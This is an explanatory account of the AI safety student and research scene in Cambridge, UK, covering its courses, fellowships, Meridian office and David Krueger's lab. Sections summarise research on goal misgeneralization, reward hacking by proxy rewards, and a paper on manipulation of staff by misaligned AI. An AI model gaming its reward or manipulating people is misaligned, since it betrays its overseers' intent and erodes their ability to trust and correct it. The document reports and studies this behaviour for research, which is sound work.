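# The AI safety student and research scene in Cambridge, UK, 2022–2025

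## How AI safety work began in Cambridge, and the case for gathering it in one city

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Between 2022 and 2025, Cambridge, UK, became one of Europe's centres for it. (Cambridge, Massachusetts, has separate groups with similar names.) Some of the work concerned policy and some concerned alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The groups that organised it grew largely out of two older interests, existential risk and effective altruism (EA). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. EA is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good.

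In 2025, a visitor could have walked round most of Cambridge's AI safety scene in an afternoon. Meridian, a shared office with 30 standing desks, was in the middle of town. Meridian said it had over 100 members, including students, think-tank staff and visiting researchers. Membership was free because Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, covered the cost. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH), a group of students and professionals founded in September 2022, worked from the same office. In the summer, the nonprofit ERA brought in paid research fellows. Meridian's autumn calendar on Luma, an events website, listed a course on language models and AI agents at the university's Engineering Department, a social in a taproom, and a weekly coworking session called "Pomodoros and Pastries". Two older research centres at the university also had an interest in the subject.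 The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk works on "the study and mitigation of existential risks", according to its *About us* page, and staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence study AI across disciplines.

### From a discussion group to BlueDot Impact

At the end of 2020, the only place in Cambridge for a newcomer curious about AI safety was a discussion group that met to talk about a paper or blog post its members had read. BlueDot Impact, the nonprofit that later grew out of these meetings, describes this as a time of "no courses, no career paths, and few people to talk to". Newcomers to the group could not tell whether they needed to know machine learning, lacked the background to follow the discussion, and drifted away. The best-informed members got little from the sessions because the level depended on who turned up.

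In November 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the problem with an organiser from EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, and offered to draw up a curriculum. The first run, from January to March 2021, was for training facilitators. Ten organisers of AI safety groups around the world took the course in two groups of five, one led by Ngo and the other by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, so that they could lead groups in the next round. For that summer round, EA Cambridge expected about 50 applications and received more than 250. It accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators, most of them outside the UK. The course became known as AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do most intellectual work as well as people can.

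After an introduction to machine learning, participants read for about two hours a week for seven weeks and discussed the reading each week in a 90-minute video call. The organisers put them in groups of around five, matched by technical background. Participants could then spend four weeks on an optional project. About 120 of the 168 attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. In the closing survey, participants put their likelihood of pursuing a career in AI safety 10% higher, on average, than before the course; 42% had become more worried about AI and 5% less worried. Only 83 people answered, and they gave their "before" and "after" figures in the same sitting, so the survey is weak evidence that the course changed what participants did, though decent evidence that they liked it.

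Others, including RAISE, had tried to build such a course and failed. In *RAISE post-mortem* (November 2021), its founder, toonalfrink, compared the two projects and was surprised to find that money, time and senior staff did not explain the difference. toonalfrink wrote that the Cambridge organisers were "simply using existing materials instead of creating their own", which left them free to concentrate on delivery.

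Jamie Bernardi, a physics graduate who had worked as a machine learning engineer at a Cambridge start-up, began running the AI safety course in 2021. He recalled in his old college's magazine that he had meant to continue his own research alongside it, until demand for the courses took over (*Jamie Bernardi*, 2023). In August 2022 he founded BlueDot Impact with Will Saunter and Dewi Erwan, using a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. Erwan had been executive director of EA Cambridge (*Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations*, Hear This Idea, 2022), so EA Cambridge lost both a leader and a programme.

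In BlueDot Impact's announcement, the founders said they left because they wanted to "focus solely on the courses". They had been running courses on AI and alternative proteins, and now had plans for professional course design and a permanent team, which is a different job from looking after a local membership. The team moved to London in 2023, though BlueDot's published history gives no reason for the move. One plausible attraction was being near government. That autumn, Bernardi described BlueDot's latest project as teaching the UK policymakers who were working on AI regulation. The courses also ran online, so little tied the team to Cambridge.

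BlueDot Impact has since grown, mostly outside Cambridge. Its *About us* page reports that it has trained over 10,000 people, has a staff of 20, has raised $71 million, and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. By headcount, it is surely the largest thing to have come out of the Cambridge reading groups.

### CERI

The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) started in April 2021, between the first two rounds of the AI safety course. According to ERA, which took over CERI's summer research fellowship from 2023, CERI began as a project at the university to raise awareness of existential risk and promote research on it. Students ran some of its activities alone and others with full-time organisers.

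Apart from the fellowship, its main offering was an eight-week introductory course, which first ran in early 2022. The syllabus covered nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics, forecasting and career choice, with one week on AI. Cambridge already had two separate eight-week programmes on AI safety, so the course had little need to cover it further. The organisers kept the EA name off the course, hoping to reach people it might put off. In *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)*, nandini and McDougall (2022) said the course was not associated with any particular philosophy. A commenter objected that nearly all of the content was effective altruist or longtermist (longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now). Both organisers conceded that they had phrased the aim badly, and McDougall agreed that the reading list relied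 too much on the philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom.

When the fellowship left, CERI went back to being a student group, with local projects such as HackX. CERI was still active a year later, and Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* (2023) records a grant towards its expenses that December.

### Four kinds of body

The scene came to contain four kinds of organisation that did different jobs, but from outside it could look like one organisation with several names, because the same few people recur throughout its history. One committee member listed in EA Cambridge's *Our Committee* mainly ran CERI, and another directed the Meridian office. Erwan advised CERI on biosecurity.

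| Kind of body | Whom it serves | For how long | Who employs its staff | What it should produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student group (CAISH; CERI after 2022) | Students, and in CAISH's case professionals too | A term or an academic year at a time | Nobody, where students volunteer; for CAISH, the company behind Meridian | People who go on to work on the problem |
| Fellowship (ERA) | Students and early-career researchers from many countries | About eight weeks | A nonprofit outside the university | A research project, and a better-informed choice of career |
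| University lab (David Krueger's) | Doctoral students and other researchers | Several years | The university | Published research and trained researchers |
| Shared office (Meridian) | People already working on such problems | Open-ended membership, or a stay of 3–12 months | Its own company | Better work by its members, and new projects among them |

CAISH fits its row least well. The students' union, Cambridge SU, lists it, and it runs courses and socials as a student society would. But it also runs MARS, a part-time research programme with outside mentors, and has had full-time paid organisers. Harrison, a co-director, told applicants in early 2025 that they would be employed by Meridian Impact CIC, so the group and the office share an employer. Meridian is a community interest company (CIC), a British legal form for businesses with a social purpose. Companies House's *Company Overview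 for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)* shows that it began in September 2021 as Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC and took its present name in May 2024.

ERA's position is less clear. In early 2023, ERA's *The Existential Risk Alliance is hiring multiple Cause Area Leads* gave an address at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for questions about where ERA could legally hire. This suggests that Rethink Priorities was handling employment for ERA. Whatever the exact arrangement, spending a summer in Cambridge with ERA did not make a fellow a member of the university.

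### The argument for a hub

Much of this activity was what its organisers call field-building: recruiting, teaching and connecting people so that more of them work on a problem. Why do it in one city? Organisers and funders gave their reasons piecemeal, in job adverts, grant announcements and forum comments. A reconstruction from those pieces has four premises:

1. *Recruitment.* People able to do AI safety work can be found and taught at a university.
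2. *Supervision.* They need senior researchers nearby.
3. *The short stay.* A short paid research stay moves them into the field.
4. *The shared building.* Working in the same building makes recruitment, supervision and short stays more effective.

If all four are true, a funder gets more from a Cambridge hub than from spreading the same money over scattered individuals. But the case for one city rests on supervision and the shared building. Recruitment and the short stay could both work well without giving a reason to gather people in Cambridge, because BlueDot recruits and teaches online and a funder can pay for eight weeks of research anywhere.

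CAISH's organisers emphasised recruitment most. According to Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *CAISH Full-Time Leadership*, they had built "one of the UK's most active AI safety talent pipelines" with two full-time staff. In July 2025 the Hub advertised for someone to help make it "a reliable pipeline from education to real jobs". Attendance figures would show that the pipeline was active, but showing that it worked requires evidence of counterfactual impact, the difference a programme made compared with what its participants would have done without it. The premise is stronger if former members entered AI safety jobs more often than similar students who never joined, and weaker if most had settled on the field before their first meeting or if an online course would have served them as well.

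On supervision, Erlebach, who ran CAISH until the summer of 2023, wrote that Cambridge had "a high concentration of AI safety researchers", and named one lab, Krueger's. Open Philanthropy funded Cambridge AI Safety Labs, a programme to pair students with experienced supervisors. In a comment on a Meridian announcement, Ryan Kidd of MATS, a large mentored research programme in Berkeley, listed further mentorship among the main concerns of MATS graduates, though after coding skills and peer-reviewed publications. He also thought that mentorship should continue throughout a project rather than come all at the start.

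None of that shows that mentors need to be nearby. ERA says its mentors come from places including the UK AI Security Institute, GovAI and Google DeepMind, none of which has its headquarters in Cambridge. If fellows with distant mentors do as well as those who can easily meet theirs in person, the premise is doubtful. A sharper test would be whether local projects suffer when a senior researcher leaves the city, as they should if the premise is right.

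Funders have backed the short stay most explicitly. The EA Infrastructure Fund spent $50,450 on ten CERI fellows in 2021. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues explained in *May-August 2021* (2021) that such programmes help people get up to speed and "test their fit for research". Shlegeris, who evaluated the grant, thought the summer had gone well, based on survey data and his "rough sense of the fellows". ERA later claimed "high counterfactual impact" on the careers of more than 120 researchers.

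Testing whether research suits people and moving them into the field are different aims. A fellow who learns that she dislikes research has had a useful summer, but she counts against the premise as organisers tend to state it. The obvious test is to compare fellows, some years later, with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If the two groups ended up in similar jobs, the fellowship mostly picked people who were already heading into the field. A list of impressive alumni cannot show whether the fellowship made a difference, because a selective programme would have such a list even if it made none.

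The organisers' case for Cambridge in particular depends on the shared building. In her reply to Kidd, a member of the Meridian team described the city as having "high talent density and low space constraints", and hoped it would complement the larger hubs in Berkeley and London. She expected visitors to find collaborators they would not otherwise meet. Kidd partly agreed about offices. He wrote that independent researchers benefit greatly from sharing one, because it provides company, feedback and lower running costs, and that the existing AI safety offices seemed to be overflowing. But he thought most researchers would do more good as employees of an effective organisation than by working independently.

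Meridian's *Visiting Researcher*, an advert for its residencies, reports that visitors get more done there in a few months than in a year of working alone. Visitors are poorly placed to judge what they would have done elsewhere, and an advert is likely to feature the most satisfied of them. Better evidence would be papers or organisations started by people who first met at Meridian, or a programme that got better results after moving in. If members mostly worked side by side on projects they had brought with them, or teamed up with people they already knew, the building would have given them cheap desks and good company, which is not enough to support the case for gathering the work in one city.

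## The university: David Krueger's lab, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre

Newcomers are presumed to need senior researchers nearby, and the ones Cambridge students were most likely to meet worked at the university. Two of its research centres were interested in the dangers of AI years before it had an alignment lab.

### The two older centres

The philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012, and a donation from Tallinn paid for setting it up. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* describes the centre's focus as the then fairly new idea that developing technologies might cause human extinction. The founders announced the centre before they had secured premises or long-term funding.

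The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence grew out of a proposal developed with CSER, according to Digital Trends. The University of Cambridge announced the centre in December 2015 in *The future of intelligence*. It had £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British grant-making charity, and partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. CSER studies anything that could end civilisation, including AI, while the Leverhulme Centre studies only AI but covers its nature and ethics as well as its dangers. Both now belong to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, as does the Centre for Human-Inspired AI.

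Their links to the newer groups ran mostly through individuals. David Krueger, who led the alignment lab in the Department of Engineering, was a research affiliate of CSER. ERA's *2024 Mentors*, which also covers 2023, includes S. J. Beard of CSER, Lorenzo Pacchiardi of the Leverhulme Centre, two of Krueger's doctoral students, and Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher affiliated with both CSER and Krueger's lab. Herbie Bradley, another mentor and a Cambridge doctoral student, had helped run CERI's 2022 summer fellowship and supervised projects through CAISH. ERA names the Leverhulme Centre as a partner, which is the only link between institutions.

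The nearest thing to a joint product was *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), a paper on AI agents with 22 authors, 14 of them at Cambridge. The Cambridge authors included Krueger, his students Lauro Langosco and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, and John Burden of CSER. Two others, Katherine Collins and Adrian Weller, listed the Leverhulme Centre among their affiliations by the time of *Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships* (Oktar, Collins and colleagues, 2025).

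Chan and colleagues treated agency as a matter of degree. They considered a system more agentic when its designers leave open how it should reach a goal, when it acts on the world without a person in between, when it behaves as if pursuing a measurable objective, and when it plans further ahead. For example, someone using a search engine for a literature review still has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the document, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. They expected such systems to concentrate power in few hands and to cause delayed harms that are hard to trace. They also insisted that calling a system an agent does not make the people who build it any less responsible.

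### Krueger's lab

Krueger arrived in 2021 as an assistant professor, after training in deep learning in Montreal. According to his University of Cambridge profile, his group was interested in deep learning, alignment and AI safety, and he was interested in any work, even outside machine learning, that could reduce the risk of human extinction from out-of-control AI.

Krueger's lab received funding quickly, but not much of it. In February 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, gave $200,000 for computing. The lab had fewer than two GPUs (the chips that train neural networks) per member and no state-of-the-art ones, according to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which the same grantmakers run. In April Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 over four years, or about $62,500 a year. It also gave £5,000 to Usman Anwar, who became a doctoral student at Cambridge, for research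 with Krueger.

The grantmakers' first reason for the computing grant was that a professor with a lab could produce "a steady pipeline of new safety researchers". They also hoped that one of Europe's first independent alignment groups would raise the subject's profile there. When reporting outcomes, they cited publications "widely regarded as pioneering", but judging the pipeline would require knowing what the lab's students did after their doctorates. Some students contributed locally before they finished, with Langosco mentoring ERA fellows in 2023 and Anwar in 2024.

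In the University of Cambridge's November 2023 interview *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?*, Krueger explained his work partly through two papers on how an AI system's goals can go wrong. Both concern reinforcement learning, in which a system called an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

### Learning the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) asked what an agent does when its skills carry over to a new setting but its goal does not. Their main test used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else.

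During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent practised on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on a single GPU, and became good at reaching the end. The researchers then moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

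When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin, and more randomness improved it further. They also worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it could not see it. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end of the level missed somewhat less often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on its behaviour.

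The agent could have been trying either to go right or to reach the end wall. The researchers examined its two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. Across 950 images from different stages of the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall. The two parts had learned different wrong goals, with the actor going right and the critic valuing the wall.

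The same thing happened in other games. An agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It had trained where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, including those it could not use.

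Langosco and colleagues also wanted a definition that distinguished pursuing the wrong goal from incompetence. Their definition compares two probabilities for the path τ that an agent follows in the new setting. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some reward, averaged over possible rewards. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability if the agent is mechanically following a fixed rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward but p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. The researchers checked this on artificial paths through a small grid. Paths that led to the goal's old location were classed as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

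A capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to do much more harm than an incompetent agent might cause by accident. The experiments show that this failure can occur even when the reward is exactly right, but not how common it is in more complicated systems. The 2% remedy offers limited reassurance because the researchers already knew to vary the coin's position.

Another team's paper with nearly the same title, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reproduced the CoinRun result and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level in training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to pursue the coin after further practice on the changed levels, without reward information from those levels. Karim Abdel Sadek, an intern at Krueger's lab, took up the problem as an ERA fellow. ERA's *Our Fellows* describes his project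 as reducing goal misgeneralization by automatically generating training levels, guided by regret, the gap between the reward an agent earns and the most it could have earned.

Of the paper's six authors, only Langosco and Krueger were at Cambridge. AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms research teams, had brought the authors together. Lee Sharkey, then at Tübingen in Germany, came up with the CoinRun test. Krueger joined after the first preprint, proposed the formal definition and one of the maze experiments, and did much of the rewriting for the version that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022.

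### When is a stand-in reward safe?

Unlike CoinRun's designers, people usually cannot write down exactly what they want, so they train the system on an approximation, or proxy. Reward hacking occurs when a system does well by the proxy but badly by the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem. Its Cambridge authors were Krasheninnikov and Krueger; Joar Skalse was at Oxford and Nikolaus Howe in Montreal.

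Call a complete way of behaving a policy, π, and write J₁(π) for the total reward it can expect under the true reward function and J₂(π) for its total under the proxy. The two functions are *hackable* if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from policy π′ to policy π improves the score but makes the real outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are unhackable.

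The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but rewards the robot only for the attic.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| π: clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| π′: clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 |

The proxy ranks π above π′, but the owner prefers π′, so the pair is hackable. If the owner instead rewards the attic and the bedroom, leaving out only the kitchen, the proxy never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms, so it is safe.

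It is safe, however, only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. The guarantee fails if the robot acts at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true measure. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true measure, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

The main theorem is that this happens quite generally. If the available policies include an open set, which roughly means a policy can be adjusted slightly in every direction, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same score. The set of all policies, including random ones, meets that condition. So does the set of all policies that come close to the best possible score, so ignoring bad policies does not help.

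This is because expected reward is linear. A policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, each multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is therefore a point in a space whose coordinates are those frequencies, and each reward function increases in one fixed direction across the space. Two reward functions that increase in the same direction rank all policies alike; otherwise, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

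For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always a non-trivial proxy that differs from the true reward and cannot be hacked. The robot's attic-and-bedroom reward is one example.

The definition counts a proxy as hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, however unlikely training is to find them. Skalse and colleagues called their own definition "arguably too strict". They pointed out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue doing so. The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee against hacking, but leaves open how often hacking occurs in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, under which a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse,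 by the true reward, than a chosen reference policy. The paper proves that its repaired proxies avoid that outcome.

### A research agenda for newcomers

By 2024 the group had turned to large language models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) set out 18 problems and more than 200 research questions. The problems ranged from the difficulty of measuring what a model can do to weak governance. The paper was mainly for junior researchers and people new to the area, and each question was meant to be about the size of a dissertation.

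Anwar led the work and Krueger was the last of its 42 authors, most of them at other universities. The six from Cambridge included Langosco, former CSER executive director Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Giulio Corsi, whom the university's Centre for Science and Policy lists as a research fellow at the Leverhulme Centre. Anyone could use the agenda's long list of possible projects, but students in Cambridge also had some of its authors nearby.

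### Krueger's departure, and who was left

Krueger had never thought research alone would be enough. In his profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, he wrote that technical work was "unlikely to play a decisive" role. In 2023 he became a research director at the Frontier AI Taskforce, the British government team that became the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). There he worked on ways to test AI systems so that developers would no longer simply "mark their own homework".

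In 2024 Krueger left for the University of Montreal and Mila, an AI institute in the city. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that organises the public against what it regards as a reckless race to build superintelligence. He took leave from his Montreal post for 2026 and was not accepting new students.

Cambridge still had people who could supervise related subjects. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page lists Umang Bhatt, a co-author of the paper on agentic systems, as an assistant professor in trustworthy AI in 2026, and Shahar Avin as an assistant research professor at CSER. At the Leverhulme Centre, Pacchiardi was working in 2024 on evaluating AI capabilities with José Hernández-Orallo and Lucy Cheke. In computer science, a supervisor's University of Cambridge page lists a student from Munich who came in 2025–26 to study the inner workings of language models,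 and one from Zurich, jointly supervised with Robert Mullins, who came in 2024 to work on attacks that make audio models misbehave. A student could therefore still find help with a safety project, but it would have been harder to find someone to run a whole group on alignment, as Krueger had.

The papers fit poorly with the premise about supervision. The goal misgeneralization team formed through an outside programme and had a preprint before Krueger joined. Skalse was at Oxford, and Alan Chan, who led the paper on agentic systems, was in Montreal. Good senior advice clearly improved some of this work, most visibly the definition in the goal misgeneralization paper, but little in these cases suggests that the adviser had to be in the same building.

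The premise is stronger when the aim is a doctorate, which requires a university, a supervisor prepared to commit for several years and some computing power. Krueger's lab provided all three in a field with few such places in Europe. It also gave the city younger researchers who could advise others, as Langosco and Anwar did at ERA. This is a good reason to fund a professor, but a weaker one to put an eight-week fellowship in the same town, since a fellow can get comments on a draft by video call.

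Krueger's departure should be the best test of the premise, but so far the result is unclear. ERA and Meridian were both still active in 2025, so the programmes outlived the lab, but their projects may have got worse. Students already enrolled could also have kept working with Krueger from a distance. In that case, the loss would appear first among applicants who would have started a doctorate with him in 2025 or 2026 and had to look elsewhere.

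## The Cambridge AI Safety Hub and the Meridian office

From September 2022, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) gave newcomers a way into AI safety that did not require starting a doctorate. Hannah Erlebach ran it for its first year as the only full-time organiser. Erlebach (2023) listed its activities as introductory reading groups, supervised group research projects and two machine learning bootcamps. The reading groups used BlueDot Impact's AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. Open Philanthropy gave £21,200 for Cambridge AI Safety Labs, a programme of several weeks that sounds similar to the group projects. The money went to Cambridge Effective Altruism, as Meridian's company was then called.

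In July 2023 Erlebach advertised for a person or group to take over CAISH that September. She told candidates to seek funding from Open Philanthropy's University Organiser Fellowship, so the San Francisco funder had a large say in who would run CAISH.

By early 2025 the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) had two full-time staff and wanted a third, at roughly £45,000–56,000 a year. Harrison, who had been co-director for about six months, offered a contract from March to June with a good chance of renewal. In July CAISH advertised again, for a technical programme manager on a 6–12 month contract. By April 2026 Justin Dollman was a co-director. Such short contracts make it hard to find out whether the teaching worked, because a student who takes a course in her first year may not look for a job until three years later, when her teacher may have left.

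Open Philanthropy originally awarded CAISH £164,884 for events, programmes, fellowships, retreats and salaries. Three organisers at the top of the 2025 pay range would together earn slightly more than that in a year.

### From a first workshop to a research project

In early 2025 a student would have started with the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH)'s *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track*, a six-week course that took 3–5 hours a week, including reading, assignments and social events. All the workshops were in Cambridge. CAISH expected nearly everyone to live there or in London, and offered to help with train fares from London for those who could not otherwise come. Applicants needed no background in AI and could specialise in technical work or policy. The topics included how to reverse-engineer a neural network and whether sanctions on the semiconductor industry would worsen or ease an AI race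 between the major powers.

The organisers named the two stages after language-model jargon. "Context Loading" consisted of one to three introductory workshops with assignments. Those who did the assignments well enough went on to "Inference Time", where they chose at least four workshops from a programme of Python sessions and policy discussions. CAISH says its alumni work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Safety Institute, but not everyone got through the course, so selection may explain some of that.

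Members could work in the Meridian office and, according to Cambridge SU, attend regular paper discussions with guest researchers from DeepMind, the university and elsewhere. Those who wanted to do research could apply to MARS, originally short for Mentorship for Alignment Research Students.

In MARS, a small team of unpaid, part-time participants works on a project with an experienced researcher. Applicants first fill in a general form, and some then take a coding test or complete a written assignment. Mentors make the final choice of their own teams, and may ask further questions, hold interviews or set take-home tasks. For the fourth round, Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application* warned that applying to each mentor could take up to two hours. The Hub encouraged mentors to withdraw if they did not find great collaborators.

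The teams then spend a week together, with free accommodation, and mentors are expected to put in about ten hours. The rest of the programme is remote. According to Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 2.0*, teams met their mentors and research managers weekly and presented their results at the end. Those in Cambridge, Oxford or London could also attend coworking sessions. CAISH asked for about eight hours a week, but some projects needed 15 or more. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 3.0 Mentor Application* offered mentors $30 an hour and put the remote phase at about ten weeks. At 8–15 hours a week, that comes to 80–150 hours per participant, or two to four weeks of full-time work.

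| Round | Application deadline | Dates | Opening week |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS 2.0 | 24 November 2024 | 13 January–15 April 2025 | Cambridge |
| MARS 3.0 | 18 May 2025 | 7 July–late September 2025 | Cambridge |
| MARS 4.0 | 1 October 2025 | 1 December 2025–mid-February 2026 | Cambridge |
| MARS V | 3 May 2026 | July–September 2026 | Oxford |

MARS became less local with each round. CAISH designed MARS 2.0 mainly for people based in the UK. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 3.0 Participant Application* said that living in the UK or Europe would make little difference to an application, and offered up to about $500 towards long flights. In 2026, Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Invitation to apply for the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers* promised to fly students from Purdue University in Indiana to Britain if they were accepted. Dollman (2026) sent a similar invitation to the University of Southern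 California.

The 2026 round was to have more than 20 projects with teams of two to four, which would mean at least 40 participants. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026) told Oxford mathematicians that the opening week would be in Oxford. The projects it highlighted for them had mentors from Goodfire, Pivotal Research, Harvard, AMD and universities in Brussels and Cagliari, but none of the mentors was listed as working at Cambridge.

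### What participants produced

The organisers say MARS participants have published at NeurIPS, ICML and EMNLP, leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Two papers give a better idea of what the programme contributed.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network's internal calculations produce its answers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses that knowledge to prove how well a model performs. For example, a small model might have to pick the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. The crude way to prove that it always succeeds is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible lists, but this soon becomes impractical for longer lists. Someone who understands how the model compares numbers may be able to rule out errors on whole classes of lists at once, which shortens the proof.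 A short proof is therefore both useful in itself and a sign that the researcher has understood the model.

The researchers credited MARS with bringing some of them together and paying for computing and in-person research sprints. But they credited the Alignment Research Center, an American nonprofit, with making the project "possible at all", and its founder, Paul Christiano, with advising them throughout. Two offices in Berkeley, Constellation and FAR Labs, hosted some of the team.

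*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) is closer to policy. It analyses the risk that an AI system with the wrong goals will manipulate people, and offers a framework for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already use safety cases for other systems whose failure could be disastrous. An AI company might try to show that its model lacks the skill to manipulate its staff, or that they would catch it trying.

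Four people wrote the paper. Two others came up with the project and guided it, which is how MARS is supposed to divide the work between participants and mentors. The four learned how to take a research project through to a finished paper. It is harder to tell whether they could have chosen a good problem themselves, which researchers eventually have to do.

CAISH's adverts list the conferences but not how many projects produced nothing. MATS, the larger Berkeley programme, has published more useful figures. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 75% of the 36 scholars in its extension phase published results in some form, and that conferences accepted 57% of those. About five months after the programme, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. MARS is unlikely to match these figures, because the MATS extension is longer and takes people who have already completed the main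 programme. But similar figures for MARS would show how often part-time projects lead to publications or full-time work on AI safety.

### A local group or an online course?

BlueDot's online course is the obvious rival to CAISH in finding and teaching people, the first premise of the case for a hub. Even some advocates of student groups saw online teaching as a reasonable substitute. *AI safety university groups*, an early argument for such groups, advised organisers who lacked time or experience to advertise someone else's online programme, such as EA Cambridge's.

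In *Why not just send people to Bluedot* (March 2025), Gergo defended local courses. BlueDot had rejected several people whom Gergo considered promising, and anyone who missed the deadline for one of its longer courses might wait months for the next. Gergo thought an experienced professional would do better with BlueDot than with a course run by students or recent graduates, but that a younger person who came through a friend would be more forgiving of a less polished course.

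One reader, Vasco, asked whether this was worth the money. In the exchange with Gergo, Vasco suggested a rough measure:

value per pound = (quality of the additional participants' future research × years by which the course speeds up their careers) ÷ cost per participant

Vasco guessed that BlueDot was more selective and cost less per participant, so a local group would have to speed up careers considerably more to be as good a use of money. For example, if a place on a local course cost three times as much and the participants were equally able, the course would have to save each of them three times as many years. Gergo replied that it depended on the circumstances.

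Because the formula counts only additional participants, a local group gains most from people BlueDot rejected and people who came only because a friend was going.

Another reader objected that, governance aside, AI safety is not a local problem, so there is no reason to focus on local groups. That reader often pointed newcomers to BlueDot's curriculum but only occasionally to its course. CAISH's first reading groups had taught the online curriculum in person. BlueDot did not plan to do much more for local groups. Adam Jones of BlueDot said it had tried working with a few and found that involving a third party in a small course could create more work than it saved.

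Some groups elsewhere have published estimates of their impact. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* reports that about 50 people joined the University of British Columbia group's programmes in the first year. Within two years, by the organisers' own count, at least four people were working on AI safety because of the group. Another group, which ran a mostly online course in winter 2023, found that about half its participants would not otherwise have engaged with the subject, but only 30 of its 118 applicants completed the course.

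*Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by an organiser at the University of Chicago, says a local group can give first-year students research experience when they have little chance of getting into SPAR, a competitive mentored programme. The organiser thought this might make them employable about a year sooner, a figure that fits Vasco's formula. They would still need at least three years to reach an organisation doing good research, which is too slow if the shortest forecasts for powerful AI are right.

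These are organisers' estimates of their own success, but they all suggest that a local group is most useful to people whom online courses and competitive programmes miss. CAISH probably reaches some of them, since a Cambridge undergraduate can go to a social without applying for anything. But it also aimed the Fast-Track at working professionals, whom Gergo would send to BlueDot, and MARS now recruits through university departments on two continents. The first premise holds up in that CAISH finds able people, some of whom finish papers. But recruitment is a weak reason to put a hub in Cambridge if CAISH can find such people in Indiana.

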